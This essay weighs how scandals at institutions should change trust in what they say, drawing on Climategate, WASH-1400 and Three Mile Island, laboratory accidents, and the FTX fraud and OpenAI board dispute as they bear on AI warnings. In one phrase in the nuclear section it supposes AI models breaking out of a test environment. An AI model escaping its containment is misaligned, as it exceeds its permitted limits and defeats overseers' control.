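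Berkeley Earth used records from about 39,000 stations, more than five times as many as earlier groups. In October 2011 it reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, in close agreement with those groups. It also found that badly placed stations showed about the same warming as well-placed ones and that the growth of cities made almost no difference to the global trend, but Watts rejected the results.

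The project resembled a dam owner admitting that the dam is weak, since neither Muller's earlier criticisms nor the Koch money would have made this result more likely. But although Muller had attacked the quality of climate research, he had also written in 2003 that carbon dioxide would probably turn out to be the worst pollutant in history. His confirmation was therefore less surprising than a committed skeptic's would have been.

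Berkeley Earth was also only partly independent. Its staff and statistical methods were new, so it could have exposed dishonesty or a programming error at East Anglia, but it used many of the same thermometers. Detecting a fault in those thermometers would require comparing them with different instruments, such as those on satellites. Two skeptical scientists, John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, compile a temperature record from satellite data, and it also shows warming.

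In 2012 Muller went further and announced that humans had caused almost all of the warming. His main argument was that the temperature curve matched the rise in carbon dioxide better than anything else he tried. Judith Curry, a climatologist who had worked on the team's earlier papers, declined to be a co-author of this one because she found the analysis far too simple. The better case for a human cause rests on physics. In 1859 John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the scandal at East Anglia has no bearing on his result.

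In 2009, someone who believed in global warming only because of the unit's temperature record had good reason to be less sure until others had checked the record. Someone who also knew about the American records, the satellite data and the physics had much less reason to change their mind. The forecasts of harm were harder to check, because they depended on models, and scientists at different institutions borrow ideas and code from one another's models.

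### How the public responded

In February 2010 Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, warned that perceived misbehavior by a few scientists could damage the credibility of science as a whole. Physics Today's *Can scientists rebuild the public trust in climate science?* quotes him and calls the affair a crisis of trust.

Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 percent to 57 percent. Fewer than a third of the 2010 respondents had heard about the emails. About half of those who had followed the story, or roughly one American adult in seven, said they now trusted climate scientists less. The loss of trust was mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic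 views. Scientists were still the most trusted source of information about global warming, with the trust of 74 percent of Americans.

Television meteorologists reacted more strongly. *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) reports a survey of 571 of them in January and February 2010, in which 82 percent had heard of the emails. Of those who had followed the story, 42 percent said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and 2 percent said the opposite. The rest reported no effect.

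| Meteorologists who followed the story | More certain that warming was not happening |
|---|---|
| Already believed in global warming | 25% |
| Did not know | 46% |
| Already disbelieved | 74% |
| Liberals | 15% |
| Moderates | 43% |
| Conservatives | 57% |

In the single-source model, a scandal should most change the beliefs of people who had trusted the source most. The meteorologists showed roughly the opposite pattern. Those who disbelieved in global warming trusted climate scientists least, yet they reported the largest effects. Maibach and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence for what one wants to believe. Expertise does not seem to have protected against it, since meteorologists with stricter professional certification reacted no differently from the others.

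But the meteorologists were reporting their own change of mind, and some who had long rejected global warming may have used the question to say so again. Those who followed the story also trusted climate scientists less than those who didn't, but Maibach and colleagues acknowledge that distrust may have led meteorologists to follow the story.

By June 2010 few Americans could recall any details of the emails or of the mistakes in the IPCC report, according to *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group. About a third remembered hearing something about the emails, but 71 percent of them could recall no details. A quarter remembered something about the mistakes, and 81 percent of them could recall no details. Only 9 percent of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and 13 percent said that IPCC reports should not be trusted.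 Since only about 5 percent could recall anything specific about the mistakes, many of those who distrusted the reports must have been relying on a general impression or on earlier opinions.

The ecologists William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used internet searches to measure public interest in climate change. According to Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014), searches jumped during the media coverage and soon fell back to their earlier level. Searches for a term they used to track skepticism were more common in the year before the two events than in the year after. This shows that curiosity faded but not that belief recovered, since people can stop searching because they have made up their minds.

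The scandal may not have caused much of the fall in belief between 2008 and 2010. The Pew Research Center asked Americans a slightly different question, whether there was solid evidence that the Earth was warming. By coincidence, its figures also fell from 71 percent to 57 percent, but between April 2008 and October 2009. The emails were released in November 2009, so the scandal cannot have caused that decline.

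In *Declining public concern about climate change*, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) blame the recession for the decline. They found that concern about the environment had fallen during earlier periods of high unemployment, and that it fell in European countries too. The weather is another possible cause. Pearce (2013), in *Weather 1, Climategate 0*, discusses research in which Americans were more likely to believe in human-caused warming if the temperature had been unusually high on the day of the interview or the day before. Scruggs and Benegal doubt that short-term weather could explain such a sudden national decline. Leiserowitz and colleagues consider other possible causes, including the economy, the weather, the change of government and a decline in media coverage, but still find that the emails had a significant effect. Most plausibly, the scandal hardened the views of people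 who already had doubts, while the recession did more to lower average concern nationally.

The Stanford surveys show no lasting loss of trust after the scandal. In 2006, 72 percent of Americans had at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment, compared with 74 percent in 2020. But a stable average can hide growing disagreement. Hyde (2026) argues in *Political polarization of trust in science* that both trust and distrust in science have increased as people on the left and right have moved apart.

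*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (2025), by Omid Ghasemi and colleagues, is the most extensive recent measure of trust in climate scientists. It covers almost 70,000 people in 68 countries. Trust in climate scientists was moderately high, but on average slightly lower than trust in scientists generally. No comparable survey exists from before 2009, so nobody can tell how much of the gap, if any, is due to the emails.

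### What the emails were evidence of

Philosophers disagree about whether the public should have treated the emails as evidence about climate change. Ben Almassi argued in 2012 that most people's evidence on the subject depends crucially on trust in the scientists who do the research, the agencies that review it, the journalists who report it and systems such as peer review. On this view, the scientists' conduct is part of the public's evidence, so it is relevant to what the public should believe.

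The University of Oxford blog series starts from a similar premise, that laypeople cannot judge climate data and must therefore judge the "epistemic character" of the researchers, meaning qualities such as impartiality and fairness to opponents. Its author concludes that the emails showed the whole field was corrupt, because eminent scientists at a central institution had behaved badly without any sign of shame. The author takes no position on whether the climate is warming.

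This inference from one group to a whole field requires the sources to be closely linked, and for the temperature record they were not. It also requires a comparison with other fields. *The Global Warming of Climate Science*, a 2010 study by Marianne Ryghaug and Tomas Moe Skjølsvold, analyzed 1,073 of the emails as a rare view of scientists at work. *The obvious answer*, a 2011 post by rasmus on a blog run by climate scientists, summarizes the study as concluding that climate science is just like any other science. If sound fields produce emails like these as often as corrupt ones do, the emails have a likelihood ratio of 1. Most people outside science don't know what researchers' private messages normally look like, so they could easily have thought the ratio was much higher.

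In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues that laypeople who learn from scientists rely on two assumptions. The epistemological assumption is that they should accept a claim if it meets scientific standards. The sociological assumption is that scientific institutions work well enough that scientists make only claims that meet those standards. Most climate skeptics accept the epistemological assumption, so they dispute the sociological one.

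But the public judges scientific institutions by what John calls a folk philosophy of science. People may think, for example, that good scientists always welcome debate, when a promising theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. Showing such people how scientists really work can destroy trust that was justified. John therefore denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, or even to be honest and sincere. He proposes instead that they should avoid "wishful speaking", which is roughly asserting things because of what they want people to believe rather than because of the evidence.

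John even allows experts to "well-lead" the public, for instance by giving a falsely precise estimate if people would ignore an honest range. Moore objects that this can work only if the experts keep it secret. Suppose the dam agency warns about 95 percent of weak dams and 5 percent of sound ones. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises a resident's belief that a dam is weak from 10 to 68 percent. If residents learn that the agency also warns about another 25 percent of sound dams, even with the good intention of keeping people alert, the ratio drops to about 3.2 and the belief to 26 percent.

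John is right that openness can lower trust. Hyde (2025) argues in *Lying increases trust in science* that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. Hyde would prefer to solve this by teaching people that science is fallible, so that ordinary mistakes no longer shock them. This seems better than hiding the mistakes, though it would take much longer.

Moore argues that few people need to judge scientists directly. Most can rely on "trust proxies", such as a parliamentary committee, a newspaper or a campaign group that shares their interests and has taken the time to investigate. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many patients could rely on its judgment. Moore considers distrust useful when it leads to this kind of scrutiny. But in 2010, many skeptics did not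 regard the official inquiries as acting for them. Muller's project briefly came closer to doing so.

Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, thinks John's account also needs a third assumption, that people should give scientific institutions priority over their rivals. Someone who hears about the climate from the IPCC, a television host and a church has to decide whom to believe when they disagree. If Figdor is right, a scandal can change beliefs without revealing anything about the evidence, by lowering the priority a listener gives to a scientific body.

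In *Glass Hospitals*, a paper about medical experts, Almassi (2025) agrees with John that a general demand for transparency is a mistake, because outsiders still need someone they trust to explain what they are seeing. He proposes instead that experts interpret their work for particular audiences, without lying to them.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate private conversation from data and methods. John's argument is strong for private conversation, since the release of the emails let millions of people judge researchers' characters from a few unfamiliar phrases. It is much weaker for data and methods, which hostile experts can test even if most people never look at them. If the unit had published its station data and computer code before 2009, its critics could have run the code instead of reading the emails.

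## When the blunder is evidence about the danger: nuclear power

The scientists at East Anglia only recorded temperatures, so their failings could not affect global warming. Other institutions manage the danger they speak about, such as a laboratory that stores deadly viruses or an AI company whose models may break out of a test environment. When one of them blunders, people learn something about the danger as well as the institution.

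### Hazard and control

For most accidents to do harm, a hazard has to arise and the measures against it have to fail:

chance of harm = chance that the hazard arises × chance that control then fails

Suppose a flood large enough to need every gate on the dam has a 10 percent chance of coming within twenty years, and residents think the gates would have a 5 percent chance of sticking during it. The chance of a breach is then 5 percent of 10 percent, or 1 in 200. If they raise their estimate of the gates sticking to 20 percent after the test gate jams, the chance of a breach rises to 1 in 50, although a flood is no more likely than before. Even that may be too low if they judge the gates by how they work on a calm day, because the storm that causes the flood may also cut power to the gate motors.

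The jam also lowers residents' trust in what the agency says. That made them less worried when the agency had warned of a breach, but it makes them more worried if the agency has called the dam safe. If the jam cuts a resident's confidence that the agency is reliable from 80 percent to 40 percent, their estimate of the chance that the dam is weak rises from about 1 percent to 4.5 percent. If a jam is also twice as likely at a weak dam, the estimate reaches about 9 percent. The American authorities who vouched for nuclear power in the 1970s were in the same position as the agency, because they also regulated it.

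### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US government's nuclear programs, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor has thousands of safety components, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls Rasmussen's task mind-boggling.

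The main danger comes from melting fuel. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the fragments keep giving off heat after the reaction stops. If the cooling systems fail, the fuel can melt even in a reactor that has shut down. To harm many people outside, the radioactive material must also escape from a nearly airtight containment building. In the formula, the meltdown is the hazard and the building is the control.

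No American power reactor of the kind Rasmussen was studying had ever melted down, so his team had no accidents to count and used two kinds of diagram instead. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could have caused it. For example, if water can flow through either of two valves, both have to stick shut to block it. If each sticks once in 1,000 tries, and the failures are independent, both will stick once in a million tries.

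The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, combined many such figures to estimate that the chance of a meltdown was about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team thought that most meltdowns would kill nobody. It calculated that an accident at any of the hundred plants that killed at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that did so. It estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

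Experience could not have supported such a low figure. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the rate were 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of no meltdown in that time, so the record ruled out little except rates higher than about 1 in 100. Anyone who accepted 1 in 20,000, a rate 200 times lower, was relying on the team's calculations for the difference.

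### The Lewis review

Few readers could check those calculations. In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its executive summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group included past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study an honest effort and its method sound. They could not tell whether its meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain its error bands were too narrow.

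One of their reasons was that the study treated failures with a common cause poorly. In the two-valve example, suppose one failure in twenty comes from something that disables both valves, such as a maintenance mistake. Both valves then stick about once in 20,000 tries instead of once in a million. A real case occurred in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems at once. But the operators improvised and kept the fuel covered with water. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the study left out this kind of adaptability, which made it too pessimistic in that respect.

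On television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis repeated that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, only that he had greatly understated the uncertainty. But more uncertainty can mean more risk. Suppose a reader considers three meltdown rates equally likely: 1 in 20,000, five times that and one fifth of it. The average is about 1 in 10,000. If the reader widens the range to a factor of fifty either way, the average becomes about 1 in 1,200, because raising the high rate adds far more to the average than lowering the low rate subtracts. The reader should then expect about eight times as many meltdowns, even though the middle estimate hasn't changed.

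The NRC accepted the criticisms on January 18, 1979. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It still supported the method and told its staff to use the study to compare the importance of different accidents. The statement was a reason to stop relying on the overall risk estimate, but not to reject everything else in the study.

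### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though engineers learned this only in the 1980s, when they could look inside. The containment building held, and little radioactive material got out.

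The accident at Three Mile Island cast doubt on Rasmussen's estimate of the risk but made his method look more credible. His team had concluded that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators were concentrating on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the research and rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not adequately reflect this finding. Leakage, an unplanned shutdown and human error all played a part in the accident, which is why a short NRC history describes Rasmussen's study as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

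The accident at Three Mile Island was also evidence of how well people controlled the hazard. AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported that the presidential commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems". Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was running at low power, but nobody made sure that operators at similar plants learned of the mistake. That failure was more worrying than a stuck valve, because an industry that does not pass on its lessons is likely to repeat other mistakes too.

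### How much one meltdown should change an estimate

According to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, the accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. If meltdowns occur at a constant rate, the probability of at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rate × reactor-years)

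This probability is 2.0 percent at the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 and 33 percent at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so the accident favored the higher rate by about 17 to 1. Someone who had been 90 percent sure of the study's rate, and had thought the higher one 10 percent likely, should have become only 35 percent sure of the study's rate. Their average estimate would have risen from about 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 1,500.

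The containment building's success was good news. Suppose the same person had thought a containment building was equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of failing in a meltdown, an average of 30 percent. One success lowers the average to 24 percent. After multiplying the two parts of the formula, the person should have considered a large release of radioactivity nearly four times as likely as before, rather than almost five times.

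The Los Alamos paper found the accident consistent with the study's probability for such a release. That was an easier test to pass, because a plant can release a little radioactivity without a meltdown. Other papers defending the study went further. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, from the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. The true rate would then have been one meltdown in 240,000 reactor-years, and the chance of a meltdown within 400 reactor-years would have been 1 in 600. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal Nuclear Technology, concluded that the study could not have underestimated the chance of a meltdown, which was a very firm conclusion to draw from so few accidents. One of its three sets of data also included US Navy reactors, and Lewis and colleagues had already questioned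 whether the Navy's experience applied to power plants.

Near misses add to the evidence from meltdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a report that the NRC released in 1982. Analysts screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, events that could have led to serious core damage. They considered 52 of these significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The analysts estimated that the rate of severe core damage in those years was between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year. The nuclear industry disputed this estimate.

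The later record does not support a rate that high. The United States has since run roughly a hundred reactors at a time, for about 4,500 more reactor-years, without a second meltdown. The table gives the probability of each part of the American record at three rates.

| Meltdowns per reactor-year | At least one in the first 400 | None in the next 4,500 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
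| 1 in 4,000 | 9.5% | 32% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.0% | 80% | 1.6% |

The full record is only about twice as likely under a rate of 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range, as under the study's central estimate. Both rates fit the record better than 1 in 1,000 does. The calculation assumes that the rate never changed, but after 1979 the industry retrained operators, redesigned control rooms and set up an institute to share lessons from incidents. The rate may well have been close to 1 in 1,000 before the accident and far lower afterwards. An accident is evidence about the controls that failed, so it becomes less relevant once people have replaced them.

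Worldwide estimates depend heavily on what counts as one accident. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with meltdowns at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one accident per 4,000 reactor-years if each reactor counts separately, or about one per 6,700 if each site counts once. Counting sites is better for judging how often accidents happen, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. With only three accidents, however, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, so even the worldwide record does not clearly rule out Rasmussen's figure. Other counts give different rates. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry estimated roughly 1 in 5,000 from the four meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and researchers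 who include partial meltdowns in early reactors get higher rates.

### Blunders by promoters and critics

The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history traces the study's troubles to this role and reports that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Rasmussen directed the work independently, but his team did most of it at AEC headquarters, and the staff director was an AEC employee. Congress was also due to decide whether to extend a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents, and the AEC had told Congress it would draw on the study in its recommendations.

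People should have discounted the Atomic Energy Commission's assurances, like the tobacco companies' denials, because of its conflict of interest. But the commission's conflict of interest was also some evidence of danger, because a regulator that wants an industry to grow may inspect it less strictly. The tobacco companies' conflict of interest was not, since a cigarette is equally harmful whatever its maker wants people to believe.

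Congress abolished the AEC in January 1975 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. This ended the formal conflict, but some habits that came with it remained. The NRC at first praised the study as "objective and meaningful". Lewis and colleagues thought part of its staff had developed something close to a "siege mentality" toward critics, though they conceded that the staff faced both rational and irrational attacks.

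Some of the critics were badly wrong. In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from nuclear weapons tests had killed some 400,000 American infants. Infant mortality had fallen quickly until about 1950 and more slowly afterwards, and he blamed fallout for the slowdown. That assumes the decline would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace, but it could have slowed for many other reasons. Ten years later he blamed Three Mile Island for several hundred infant deaths, while the health effects predicted in the Los Alamos paper were too small to measure.

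Someone who feared radiation only because of Sternglass should have gone back to what they believed before hearing him. His mistakes had no bearing on the chance of a meltdown, because he didn't run or inspect reactors.

The dispute over Sternglass's first claim reflected badly on the AEC too. Arthur Tamplin, a scientist at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, checked the claim and put the number of deaths at no more than about 4,000. Tamplin and his colleague John Gofman later said that AEC officials had urged him to publish his criticism of Sternglass without the 4,000 estimate. If so, the AEC was right that Sternglass had exaggerated, but readers had reason to wonder what it had left out of its other statements. Tamplin's estimate was fairly credible because it was unwelcome to both his employer and Sternglass.

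### Accidents at disease laboratories

The AEC reassured the public about a hazard that it helped to control, whereas the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns the public about diseases and also handles the microbes that cause them. In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had failed to kill a batch of anthrax bacteria before passing it on, possibly exposing dozens of staff. In July it disclosed that another laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with a deadly strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. The public also learned that month that workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health.

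These accidents gave people reason to think that microbes escape from laboratories more often than they had supposed, particularly since less experienced laboratories would probably do no better. They didn't cast doubt on what the CDC said about how dangerous anthrax or bird flu is. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and cited the accidents among its reasons. None of the accidents had happened in such an experiment, so the case for the pause depended on how similar the safety procedures were. The pause lasted until December 2017.

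### Trust and public opinion after accidents

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. In a study he reported, 103 college students imagined living near a nuclear power plant and read 45 possible news items about it. They judged whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had much larger effects than good news, such as a year without reported problems. The only good news with a strong effect was that local citizens and environmentalists had formed an advisory board with legal power to shut the plant down.

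Slovic's students may have been weighing the evidence correctly. Suppose that good managers get through 98 percent of years without a reported problem and bad managers get through 85 percent. A quiet year is then only 1.15 times as likely under good managers as under bad ones. If reporters expose a cover-up in 1 percent of years at well-run plants and 10 percent at badly run ones, a cover-up is 10 times as likely under bad managers, and it would take about sixteen quiet years to offset that evidence. The advisory board is stronger evidence of good management than a quiet year because managers with something to hide would fight hard to prevent it.

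Later researchers found that the asymmetry depends on the kind of news and on who hears it. In 2005 Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that it was stronger for news about specific events than for news about general policies, and stronger for nuclear power than for the drug industry. This matters because much of Slovic's bad news was about events and much of his good news was about policies. In a 2004 study of genetically modified food in Britain, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that people's existing attitudes affected how they responded to good and bad news. These experiments all used imagined news, and none followed a real institution over the years it might need to regain trust.

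Polls after real accidents show large falls in support for nuclear power, and also recoveries. CBS News, at first with The New York Times, asked Americans over several decades whether they approved of building more nuclear plants:

| Date | Approved |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

The polls were taken years apart, so other things may have caused part of each change. The accidents also differed in how much they revealed about US reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design without an American-style containment building, so the accident was weak evidence about US plants. Fukushima's reactors were an American design with containment structures similar to those at about two dozen US plants, though few of those plants could face a tsunami. A well-informed American should have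 learned more about US reactors from Fukushima, yet approval was lower after Chernobyl.

Gallup's long-running question about whether people favor using nuclear energy shows less lasting damage to support. Support was 57 percent just before the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and the same a year later. A majority opposed nuclear energy only in 2016, when there had been no recent accident and gas prices were low. By March 2025 support was 61 percent, one point below its 2010 record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59 percent of Americans favored more nuclear plants, up from 43 percent in 2020.

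Support for nuclear power in 2026 varied with the question asked. Gallup (2026) found in March that 46 percent of respondents wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39 percent in 2021. Asked about building a plant in their own area, 45 percent were in favor and 53 percent were opposed, down from 63 percent opposed in 2001. In the same month, 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). Bisconti Research (2026), which has long polled for the nuclear industry, put general support at about three quarters in an online survey in May.

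Higher support does not necessarily mean that people think accidents are less likely, because many supporters may just care more about cutting emissions than they did in 2020. When Pew Research Center asked supporters in 2025 for their main reason, 40 percent said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, and only 13 percent said that it was safe. Among opponents, 44 percent gave safety as their main reason.

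## Warnings about AI: FTX, the OpenAI board and the disputes of 2026

Several AI companies have told the public that the technology they are building might destroy humanity, whereas the nuclear industry said its reactors were safe. Many of the people who warned about AI earlier belong to a small movement, and one of its best-known donors turned out to be a fraudster. Since 2022, his fraud, a boardroom dispute and a resignation have each started an argument about whether to believe the warnings.

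### The fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. It collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and billions of dollars turned out to have gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity's future. In 2022 his foundation paid for research on AI safety, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

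As evidence about AI, the fraud is like the theft by the dam agency's treasurer. Bankman-Fried was not an AI researcher, and hardly anyone feared AI because of what he said. His money can't have produced the main arguments, which are older than FTX. Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) mentions I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing's who warned of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Research that Bankman-Fried paid for deserves the same scrutiny as any sponsored research, but most of the field's work did not depend on his money.

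A more serious argument concerns the movement's ethics. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) contends that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues justified crimes against living people by the number of future lives they expected to save. People who reason like this might also exaggerate a danger to get the world to act on it. Someone who privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent might feel justified in announcing 20, which is a good reason to distrust their numbers. But there is little reason here to think they made the danger up, because someone who saw no danger would not expect to save any future lives by exaggerating it. Goertzel thinks it would be unfair to blame all effective altruists for what Bankman-Fried did.

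Others asked how people who missed a fraud among their friends could foresee the end of the world. Some of them had been warned. According to *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, a group of Alameda's early employees tried to force Bankman-Fried out in April 2018 because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. When they failed, they resigned together and told the Centre for Effective Altruism not to trust him. He stayed on the board of its US branch until 2019. This reflects badly on how the movement's leaders supervised one another, but it is much weaker evidence about their judgment of AI, because professional investors with a lot of money at stake missed the fraud too.

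Few Americans could have changed their minds about AI because of FTX's link to effective altruism, since few know what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that often studies the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. After reading people's explanations of effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 percent knew what it was. The scandal does not seem to have made the movement famous. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* describes polls from May 2022 to October 2023, a period that includes the collapse, and finds no dramatic rise in awareness.

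In 2025, 65 to 70 percent of the few people who knew of effective altruism viewed it favorably. Among those who passed the stricter of two tests of awareness, people who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The scandal may have caused the gap, but only about 60 to 110 of the 5,600 respondents, or 1 to 2 percent, knew of the movement. People who have heard of FTX probably also differ from others in how closely they follow technology and finance, and some may have learned of effective altruism only because of the fraud.

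The movement's members reacted more. In December 2022, according to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, about half of respondents had new concerns about the movement's central organizations, norms and leaders. Average satisfaction fell slightly but remained positive. The respondents' concerns were about the right things, because the fraud was mostly evidence about how the movement chose and supervised the people it trusted.

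These surveys measured opinions of a movement rather than of AI. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Americans were significantly more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021. ChatGPT came out the same month FTX collapsed, so nobody can isolate the effect of the fraud on that worry. If the fraud did make people worry less, other events more than offset it.

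### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

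The board gave no details, but Semafor reported at the time that its reasons were "thought to be related to their worries about the risk of AI". Semafor also quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had seen skeptics predict that the affair would discredit any concern about AI safety forever. Mowshowitz added that they said this every week, but were much louder and more credible this time.

Critics of the directors mainly questioned their competence. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) argued that effective altruists had a "strange detachment from practical expertise", and cited an early report that the board had not thought it needed advice from lawyers or communications professionals. The article said that three of the six directors had deep ties to the movement. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* agreed about Helen Toner and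 Tasha McCauley, but not about Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora. It pointed out that half of the directors who removed Altman were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded, so inexperience could hardly explain the failure. It also noted that Semafor had not told readers that Bankman-Fried was once its largest outside investor.

Dismissing an executive takes very different skills from judging whether people could control a machine more intelligent than they are. If the directors botched the dismissal, that is a reason not to put them in charge of another company, but hardly a reason to doubt Good's argument of 1965.

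Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to AI startups and to groups linked to effective altruism, drew a different conclusion. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them. Weeks earlier, Microsoft's president had argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta. Tallinn treated the affair as evidence about how well people control the hazard. An observer might have thought there was a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would someday try to release a disastrous system, and a 30 percent chance that the board would then fail to stop it, which makes the chance of disaster 6 percent. If the events of November raised the chance of the board failing to 80 percent, the chance of disaster would rise to 16 percent.

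This inference is fairly sound whatever the directors' reasons were, because employees and investors had a lot to lose from any attempt to remove Altman. But the directors might have prevailed if they had explained themselves, so 80 percent may be too pessimistic.

The skeptics' inference depended much more on the directors' reasons, which soon looked different. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted within their authority, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. If this is correct, the affair can't show that fear of AI makes people reckless, because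 fear of AI did not cause it.

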